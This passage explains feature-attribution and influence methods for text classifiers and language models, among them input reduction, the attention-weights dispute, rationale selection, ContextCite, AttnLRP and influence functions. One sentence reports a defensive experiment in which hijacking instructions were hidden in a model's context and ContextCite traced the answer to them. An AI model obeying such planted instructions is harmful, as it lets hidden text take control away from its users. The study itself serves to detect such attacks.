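If highlights identify the words a model needs, deleting the others should not change its answer. Feng and colleagues tested this with input reduction, which deletes the least important word, recomputes the importance of the rest, and repeats this as long as the model's answer stays the same. On the spam message, the method works as hoped. It deletes "click" and stops at "free" and "prize", because removing either word would reverse the decision.

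Neural networks behaved very differently. One model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Such cases were typical. The researchers tried three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. To find the shortest possible inputs, the search considered several deletions at each step, and on average about two words remained. When people saw the shortened questions, their score fell from 81% to 32% for paragraphs and from 76% to 41% for images. For paragraphs, other participants preferred the remaining words to words left by random deletion only slightly more than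 half the time. Input reduction gave similar results on sentiment classification.

The order of the deletions helps explain what went wrong. One paragraph named the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question was where the Broncos had practised. The first word deleted was "Broncos", which made the question impossible to answer, but the model stayed about 90% confident. Leave-one-out correctly gave "Broncos" a low importance, because the model hardly used it. The fault lay in the model, which had never learned to lower its confidence when a question was incomplete.

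The highlights were also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step, after the program deleted only the word it had ranked lowest. A reader who takes each shade as a word's separate contribution, as in a weighted sum, would not expect one harmless deletion to reorder the remaining words.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding them for being uncertain about the reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Reduced questions about a paragraph grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's score on these questions rose from 32% to 52%. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can at least guess at.

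A more thorough remedy is to train the model on text with missing words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to restore tokens hidden behind a mask symbol, with anywhere from none to all of the text hidden. Masking a word to measure its importance then produces the kind of input the model was trained on. Highlights still depend on which other words are visible, because a word's importance depends on context in language itself as well as in the model.

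### The dispute over attention weights

Many text classifiers compute something that already looks like a highlight. An encoder turns the tokens into a list of hidden states h₁ to h_T, one per token. An attention layer gives each state a weight αₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier decides from the weighted average:

h = Σₜ αₜ·hₜ

Shading each word by its weight is easy, and researchers often presented the result as an explanation. But each weight applies to the state hₜ rather than to the word alone. The usual encoder at the time was an LSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions and carries information along, so the state at "waste" may also contain information from the rest of the sentence. Transformers also mix information between tokens, in every layer.

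Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran two tests of attention highlights. The first compared how attention ranks words with how gradients and leave-one-out rank them, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For LSTM classifiers of film reviews, τ averaged about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. For posts about hockey or baseball, it was only about 0.1 with either. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets, which supports the idea that the correlations were low because the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words.

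Low correlations could also arise because a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose ranking by importance is arbitrary. But this noise should also have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as the truth, and accepted that attention might still agree with them on the few most important words.

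In their second test, Jain and Wallace checked whether different attention weights would change the prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights among the words. In many texts the prediction barely moved, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights concentrated on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the prediction stayed the same. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

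This can happen when the LSTM has already encoded its prediction in every hidden state. If each hidden state on its own would lead to a score of 0.8, any set of attention weights gives an average of 0.8. One exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital records. When a record did indicate diabetes, moving the attention usually changed the prediction, probably because only a few words revealed the diagnosis.

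Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation test convincing but objected to the second test. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any model would produce the new ones. A film review has about 179 words and the output is a single number, so it would be surprising if no other weights gave the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

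They proposed stricter tests. One fixed all the attention weights at equal values and retrained the model. On two news datasets, performance fell by less than 0.01, so these classifiers didn't need attention and could not show whether it explains their decisions. Another test trained the same model from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies when no one deliberately alters it. It varied a lot for records without diabetes, so the altered weights for those records are less striking.

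A third test used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word on its own. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not improve its results. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The last row uses weights from a specially trained adversary.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
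|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than the ones the simple network learned, so they contain information about which words matter to the task. The test does not show whether the LSTM relied on those words.

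The adversary was a complete model, trained to match the original's predictions while giving weight to different words. It succeeded on all four datasets. On film reviews, it matched the original's F1 score with clearly different attention weights, though these were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by hand. The adversary's weights usually guided the simple network poorly, which suggests that they were less meaningful. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may offer a plausible explanation, but that the adversary is a concern for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation of a prediction. A defender of attention could reply that the adversary has different parameters and may work differently.

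Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and reached a middle position. Larger weights tended to have larger effects on the predictions, but gradients often predicted those effects better. Researchers still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides of the dispute, then removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the predictions change. This check is better evidence than the weights alone because it runs the model without those sentences.

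### Models that select words before classifying

Another approach is to build a classifier that sees nothing except the highlighted words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector marks each word with zₜ = 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and a predictor makes its prediction from the kept words alone. These words are called the rationale. Training minimises

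cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁·Σₜ zₜ + λ₂·Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The second term penalises long rationales and the third penalises scattered ones. Keeping two adjacent words in the middle of a text creates two switches between 0 and 1, while keeping two separate words creates four. Because a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, the program learns without example rationales by sampling several selections and making those with a low total for the three terms more likely.

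Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For one five-star appearance rating, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Of the words selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% of the words with the most attention in another model.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls such models faithful by construction, because the predictor cannot use words it never receives. But the selector reads the whole text, and its choice of words can carry information that the words do not. Suppose a selector for the spam filter passes on "free" when the message contains both "free" and "prize", and otherwise passes on nothing. The predictor flags a message whenever it receives a word. Together they match the filter on all eight inputs, but the rationale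 "free" does not show that the selector also checked for "prize".

In the extreme case, the rationale is meaningless. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a code in which the selector keeps one comma for one class and one full stop for the other, so the predictor only has to learn which mark stands for which class. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) reports that such a code developed in an experiment where the selector received the label predicted by another classifier. It also cites Jacovi and Goldberg's 2021 argument that any selector powerful enough to work out the label itself can create such a code.

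A classifier can stay accurate while its rationales get much worse. *FR* (2022) deliberately skewed the selector before training on the palate ratings. With the mildest skew, the standard method was 87.2% accurate, and its rationales had an F1 score of 43.9 against the words people had marked. With the strongest skew, its accuracy was 87.6%, but its F1 score was only 8.8. FR's own method, in which the selector and the predictor share an encoder, still had an F1 score of 51.0 with the strongest skew.

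This can happen even when the data contain no misleading pattern. Suppose "hello" and "thanks" are each as common in spam as in other messages. If the selector keeps "hello" from spam and "thanks" from the rest, "hello" becomes a perfect sign of spam in the text the predictor receives, though it isn't one in the full messages. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) identifies this risk in clean datasets. Larger encoders have not removed the difficulty. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which selection with pretrained language models produced poor rationales.

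In Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative, which *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises, the model classifies the full text first, then adds words to a rationale until those words alone lead to the same answer. This stops the selector from determining the answer, but no longer guarantees that the model used only those words. Input reduction also showed that the word "did" alone can lead to the same answer as the full text.

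### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues combined seven datasets with human-marked rationales into a benchmark, ERASER, and defined two measures of faithfulness that are now standard. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen class for text x, and r the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means those words are nearly enough by themselves to produce the prediction. For methods that rank all words, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

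The two measures can rank highlights differently. The table shows both for the spam message with all three words, with the score of 3 in place of a probability. "Prize" is interchangeable with "free".

| Highlighted words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score from them alone | Sufficiency | Decision from them alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | flagged |
| free, click | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | not flagged |
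| free | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | not flagged |
| click | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | not flagged |

Among the two-word highlights, {free, click} ranks highest on comprehensiveness and {free, prize} on sufficiency, for the same reason that opposite rankings of these words did best on the deletion and insertion tests. Replacing the score with any probability that rises with it would give the same results. Among one-word highlights, "click" ranks highest on sufficiency, even though it is the only word that never affects the decision. Measured by the decision instead of the score, {free, prize} is the better pair, because deleting either pair stops the filter from flagging the message, but only {free, prize} is enough to get it flagged.

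A similar conflict appears in trained networks. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers trained on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. Of the ten versions it reports, the one with the best comprehensiveness (0.479) had a sufficiency of 0.067, while the one with the best sufficiency (−0.033) had a comprehensiveness of 0.406.

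Both measures also run the model on text with words removed. The question reduced to "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of 0. A good sufficiency score can therefore be a sign of an overconfident model.

### Comparisons with words that people marked

ERASER also measures plausibility, by checking how highly a method ranks the words that people marked. These are the results for one classifier of film reviews:

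| Source of the ranking | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. LIME had an advantage on comprehensiveness because both rely on deleting words. Still, the word lists that looked most convincing were usually not the ones whose removal affected the model most.

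In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on HateXplain. They trained a separate classifier for each explanation method, adding a penalty when the method's highlights differed from the words people had marked. They also used a dataset of posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In the table, agreement is the F1 score against the human marks, and the drop is how much the classifier's confidence falls when the top words are removed.

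| Method | HateXplain: agreement | HateXplain: drop | Hinglish: agreement | Hinglish: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

On HateXplain, attention agreed best with people, and removing the words highlighted by integrated gradients lowered confidence the most. LIME came last on both measures, but it agreed best with people on the Hinglish posts. The rankings are also hard to generalise because each row describes a different classifier, trained to produce the kind of agreement that the table measures. In addition, LIME could highlight fewer than ten words and the other methods up to 25, and removing more words will usually lower confidence further. When the researchers highlighted all words above a threshold instead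 of a fixed number, the drop for integrated gradients on Hinglish doubled to 0.82.

The human marks used as a standard also vary between annotators. Muscato and colleagues report that HateXplain's annotators agree on which words to mark at a level of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote hides this disagreement. If only one of three annotators marks a word, it counts as irrelevant, and a method that highlights it loses points.

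Some researchers now replace the human marks with a language model's. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) reports that its new method identifies important words in HateXplain and two other datasets much better than integrated gradients or SHAP. The researchers compared each method's results with GPT-4.1's ranking of the words by importance to the label. As a check, two people ranked the words in 100 sentences from each dataset. On HateXplain, the overlap between their rankings was 0.62, where 1 means identical, and the overlap with GPT-4.1's was 0.54. GPT-4.1 was therefore a fair substitute for a human annotator, but it was given only the sentences and labels, not information about how the classifiers had used the words.

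## Highlighting the input behind a language model's answer

A text classifier makes one prediction per text, but a language model that writes an answer makes one for every token. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 predictions, each with its own score to explain.

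The chain rule of probability combines these into one number. The probability of an answer with tokens r₁ to rₙ is

P(answer | prompt) = P(r₁ | prompt) · P(r₂ | prompt, r₁) · … · P(rₙ | prompt, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give an answer with a probability of 0.36.

Two difficulties remain. First, later tokens in the answer depend on earlier ones. Suppose the model repeats a date from a document in its first sentence and uses it in a calculation in its second. Deleting the date from the document may hardly affect the probability of the second sentence, because the first sentence still contains it. Second, the input can be very long. A question about the news may come with several full articles, and deleting their words one by one would take thousands of runs of the model.

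### ContextCite: removing sentences at random

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work by deleting whole sentences, many at a time. It needs the context, the question, the answer and the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, but no access to the model's parameters.

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability ½ and delete the rest.
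3. Run the model on what is left and record the probability p of the original answer. The model does not write a new one.
4. Convert p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to fit with a weighted sum.
5. Repeat this with other random selections, then fit a weighted sum with one coefficient per source. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The coefficients are the attributions.

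To explain a single sentence of the answer, the method uses the probability of that sentence given the answer so far.

ContextCite is close to LIME, but it needs far fewer runs of the model because it gives most sentences a weight of zero. In one example with 98 sentences of context, an ordinary linear fit would have needed at least 99 runs, while ContextCite used 32. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the answer's probability by a factor of two or more, and even long contexts tended to contain only a handful of relevant sentences.

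Random deletion also handles repetition better than deleting one sentence at a time (leave-one-out). Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact, and the converted probability is 4 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both an attribution of 0. Among random selections, the average is 4 when A is present and 2 when it is absent, so without the penalty A gets an attribution of 2, and so does B.

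Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the attributions by deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They also used the attributions to predict how random deletions would rank by effect, and compared the prediction with the actual ranking. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, leave-one-out and a measure of similarity in meaning. The ranking test suits ContextCite particularly well, because the method fits its coefficients to random deletions of the same kind. Attention came close with the model Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

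### AttnLRP: passing relevance back through attention

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers. The method needs full access to the network, but explaining one output token takes only about as much computation as a single backward pass, however long the prompt is.

The older LRP rules suit weighted sums. An attention layer also multiplies two things the model has computed: the attention weights, which come from a softmax, and the "values", which are the information each token passes on. AttnLRP adds one rule for the multiplication and another for the softmax.

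For a product, each factor gets half the relevance. In the spam filter, the term 2·x1·x2 gives "free" and "prize" 1 each, so a message with all three words gets (1, 1, 1). For the softmax, the rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where xᵢ is an attention score before the softmax, sᵢ the resulting weight, and R′ the relevance arriving from above. This rule does not preserve the total. A softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are 0, and Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the relevance to this default behaviour instead of to any token.

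They found AttnLRP more faithful than the alternatives they tried on several language models and vision transformers. But You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, showed that the halving rule depends on the order of multiplication. Take x1·x2·x3 with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24:

| How the network computes it | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
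| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The function is the same in both cases, so the objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised against the original LRP applies here too.

You et al. also tested CP-LRP, an older variant that treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. On BERT-based sentiment classifiers, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. Leave-one-out is a questionable standard here because it gives a score of 0 to both of two sentences that repeat each other. *Revisiting LRP* points out that LRP methods for transformers had ignored positional encoding, which represents each token's position, and so lost any relevance that depends on position.

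### Attribution graphs: credit that passes through the reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A method that measures only the prompt's direct effect on the final sentence misses its indirect effect through those steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025) include this indirect effect in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their framework, CAGE, applies any existing attribution method to every generated sentence, with the prompt and the earlier generated sentences as inputs. It sets negative attributions to zero and rescales the rest so that the attributions for each generated sentence add up to 1.

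Suppose a prompt consists of the sentences "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and "She gives away 2 pens". The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10", and the shares are as follows:

| Generated sentence | From "3 boxes of 4" | From "gives away 2" | From "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| 12 − 2 = 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Counting only direct effects, the boxes played no part in the answer. CAGE passes the intermediate step's 0.6 back to the prompt. The first sentence gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the second 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. If A is the full table of shares, with a row and a column for every sentence, a single formula adds up all paths of any length:

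Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A·(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This calculation is quick. Most of the cost lies in running the underlying method for every generated sentence instead of only the last.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems into which they had inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." several times. They measured coverage, the share of the original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, by 40% on average. With a method that replaces sentences one at a time, coverage on Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.23 to 0.43. However, evenly spread attributions score higher on this measure, and passing credit along chains tends to spread it. The deletion tests are better evidence, and CAGE did better in every one they reported, although the average improvements were smaller,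 at 11% on two datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems.

Dropping negative attributions hides sentences that made the answer less likely, but Walker and Ewetz found that keeping these attributions made the results unstable. They describe the graph as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not a representation of the model's internal computation.

### When a test keeps more text for one method than for another

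In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (January 2026) identified a weakness in some deletion tests for decoder-only models, the usual kind of language model, which write from left to right. The tests are "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Instead of removing a fixed number of words, they keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and replace the embeddings of the others with zeros. The tests therefore keep more of the text for a method with higher attributions on average, and the model's output stays closer to the original.

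The table shows results for film reviews. Blanking the whole text causes some damage, and sufficiency here is the share of that damage that the kept words prevent, so higher is better. Value Zeroing measures the effect of blanking each token's representation, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

| Source of the attributions | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
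|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which also kept far more words than the rest.

To make the methods comparable, Huang and Chan raise each method's attributions to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. Suppose one method gives three words 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 1. Squaring the first set gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 1.01, so both methods now keep about one word on average. Raising attributions to a power doesn't change the ranking within each method. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from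 5% to 95% and average the results.

After the correction, random numbers had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested. No method was clearly best on sufficiency, but Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness. Random numbers still beat some established methods on comprehensiveness, and the methods were mostly better than random only when the target share was above half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words wrongly or the models need a lot of context for the task.

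### Evidence in one place and evidence spread out

How well a method does also depends on where the evidence is. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's own method, LTP, starts from the direction in the model's internal space that raises the answer token's score. It traces this direction back through the layers, following both the information that tokens pass on and the attention and gating that control its flow.

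They blanked the highest-ranked tokens and measured the probability of the correct next token, then blanked everything except those tokens and measured it again. The first probability should be low and the second high, so the table shows the second minus the first. Every method keeps or loses the same number of tokens, which avoids the problem that Huang and Chan found.

| Method | Factual recall | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
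|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Simple attention does almost as well as LTP on reading comprehension, where the answer is usually in one short passage. The other methods do much worse than LTP on film reviews, where the verdict is spread over many words. DePass, which splits the model's hidden states into a contribution from each token, does worse than a random order.

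The low figures for reviews partly reflect the task. When Jantsch and colleagues blanked words in random order, the model's confidence stayed fairly high, because the remaining words usually indicated the same verdict. No ranking can produce a large drop if most words are redundant. This does not explain LTP's lead, though, since every method was tested on the same reviews. The comparison did not include ContextCite or AttnLRP.

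LTP also needs only one forward and one backward pass. On the reading task it took 129 seconds, compared with about 5,450 for DePass.

### Whether removing text is a valid test

Blanking a token's embedding gives the model a kind of input it was not trained on. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues argued that the output then shows how the model extrapolates, not what role the token played. For an attribution to be faithful, they require that it predict the effect of changing the input (agreement) and that the changes be of a kind the model was trained on (validity). By this standard, masking tests are valid for their own model, which learned to restore masked text, but not for ordinary language models.

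The argument is strongest against replacing parts of the input with zeros or random tokens. It is weaker against ContextCite, which deletes whole sentences, because ordinary models are trained on many texts that lack any given sentence. But deleting half of an article still leaves pronouns that refer to nothing and steps that no longer follow.

Training on masks also does not guarantee that attributions agree with the effect of deleting several words together. Even if the spam filter is trained on messages with missing words, deleting one word at a time counts the joint effect of "free" and "prize" twice, so their attributions add up to more than the effect of deleting both.

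Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid masks altogether. They compare the answer's probability under the actual prompt with its average over every token that could stand in the same position, weighted by how likely the model finds each token there:

attribution = ln [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

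Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" with probability 0.9. If the model gives "France" a 5% chance of appearing in that position, and no other word there would lead to "Paris", the average probability of "Paris" is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The attribution of "France" is then ln(0.9 / 0.045), or about 3. Unlikely inputs have little weight in the average, so the method suits ordinary models. But the exact average has one term for every token in the vocabulary. And as with realistic fillings for images, the rest of the input can reveal the missing part. If the prompt mentions France twice, both mentions get attributions near 0.

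### What the model used and what supports the answer

A highlight of the text that led to an answer is easy to confuse with a citation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused the model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for support may find nothing in the context, but ContextCite, their contributive method, should point to the misread sentence.

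The difference has practical uses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sources that had most influenced its answer and asked it whether those sources showed the answer to be correct. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better than when it received the whole context. The researchers also hid instructions in the context meant to hijack the answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

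Contributive attribution is harder when a company's model returns only text, without probabilities. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network on a model's prompts and answers to recognise which sentences belong together. A second network uses what the first has learned to mark the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of an answer. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. A sentence that matches the answer could be marked even if the model would have written the same thing without it.

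This happens easily with facts the model learned in training. Suppose the context states that Paris is the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.99 with that sentence and 0.98 without it. The sentence fully supports the answer but barely affects its probability. ContextCite can show this by giving every source an attribution near zero, but CAGE cannot, because its shares always add up to 1, so influences of 0.01 and 0.03 become 25% and 75%, just as influences of 1 and 3 would. Finding where the model learned the fact requires examining its training data.

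## Computing which training examples influenced a prediction

Tracing a prediction back to its training data starts from a question about retraining: if one example had been missing, how different would the prediction be? Leave-one-out retraining answers it directly:

effect of removing z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on all the data)

where f is the score or loss for the prediction being explained. A complete explanation takes one new training run for every training example, so most methods estimate the difference instead.

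A search for similar examples does not show which training examples influenced a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They estimated that many training images of 7s made the classifier worse at recognising a 7 in a test image, because the model treated the two 7s as very different. Measured by pixel similarity, every training 7 had looked helpful. For a network that told dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a clownfish were photographs of dogs.

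### The influence function

Koh and Liang adapted the influence function, a tool from statistics that dates from the 1970s. Instead of removing an example, it changes the example's weight very slightly and calculates how the trained model would respond. Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. The derivation has five steps:

1. Give example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z.
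2. At the new minimum the gradient is zero: ∇R(θ) + ε·∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. Call the move from the old minimum to the new one Δ. The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, so after a small move it is about H·Δ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move.
4. Substituting this gives H·Δ + ε·∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. Multiplying the move by the gradient of f gives the change in the prediction:

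change in f ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last factor, ∇L, is the gradient of the example's loss at the trained parameters. With log loss, its size is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. A spam message with a probability of 0.51 therefore has a gradient 49 times as large as one with 0.99, if they are otherwise alike. Outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have high influence because the model gives their labels a low probability.

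The factor H⁻¹ accounts for how much the rest of the data constrains the parameters. If moving the parameters in some direction would worsen the fit to many examples, the curvature in that direction is high and the parameters move little. The gradient ∇f measures how much the prediction depends on the parameters that moved.

Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children from the data. Three of those four had returned, and the model misjudged many other children. For one such error, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. They had this much influence because resistance was low, as hardly any other patients constrained what the model learned about being a child.

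### A model that predicts an average

The formula is easy to check on a one-parameter model that predicts the average of its training values. If the values are 1, 2 and 6, it predicts 3. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the gradient for a value y is 3 − y and the Hessian is 1. The prediction is the parameter itself, so ∇f is also 1. The estimated change for the value 6 is therefore ⅓ × (3 − 6) = −1.

| Value removed | New prediction | Actual change | Influence estimate |
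|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 3.5 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The estimates have the right signs and order but are too small, because the formula includes the curvature of all three examples, even the removed one. Removing a value y from n values with average m changes the average by (m − y)/(n − 1), while the estimate is (m − y)/n. The actual change is thus 50% larger than the estimate with 3 values, but only 1% larger with 101.

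In larger models, the size of the Hessian is the obstacle. Koh and Liang's classifier for all ten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries. The Hessian of a network with 10 million parameters would have 100 trillion. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian by using a procedure that needs only its product with a list of numbers, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. The program solves for ∇f · H⁻¹ once per prediction, then multiplies the result by the gradient of each training example.

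For the digit classifier, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. For a small convolutional network, the correlation was still 0.86, but Koh and Liang tested it by removing each example and continuing training from the existing parameters, rather than retraining from scratch. This procedure is closer to what the formula describes.

### Why neural networks break the assumptions

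The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified five reasons why influence estimates and retraining disagree in neural networks:

- A network has many equally good minima. Retraining from scratch may end at a different one, while the influence function describes a small move from the current one.
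- The Hessian may have no inverse. Programs add a small number to the curvature in every direction, called damping, which has the effect of penalising moves away from the current parameters.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If retraining runs for longer, part of the change comes from the extra training and not from the missing example.
- The formula treats the effect of an example as proportional to its weight.
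- Programs only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

The approximations in the last two points mattered much less than the rest. To show this, Bae and colleagues defined another way to remove an example, which the influence function should match. It adjusts the trained network to raise its loss on that example while penalising changes to its other predictions and its parameters. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with three ways of removing an example from networks trained on handwritten digits.

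| Network | Retrained from the start | Trained further without the example | Adjusted with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
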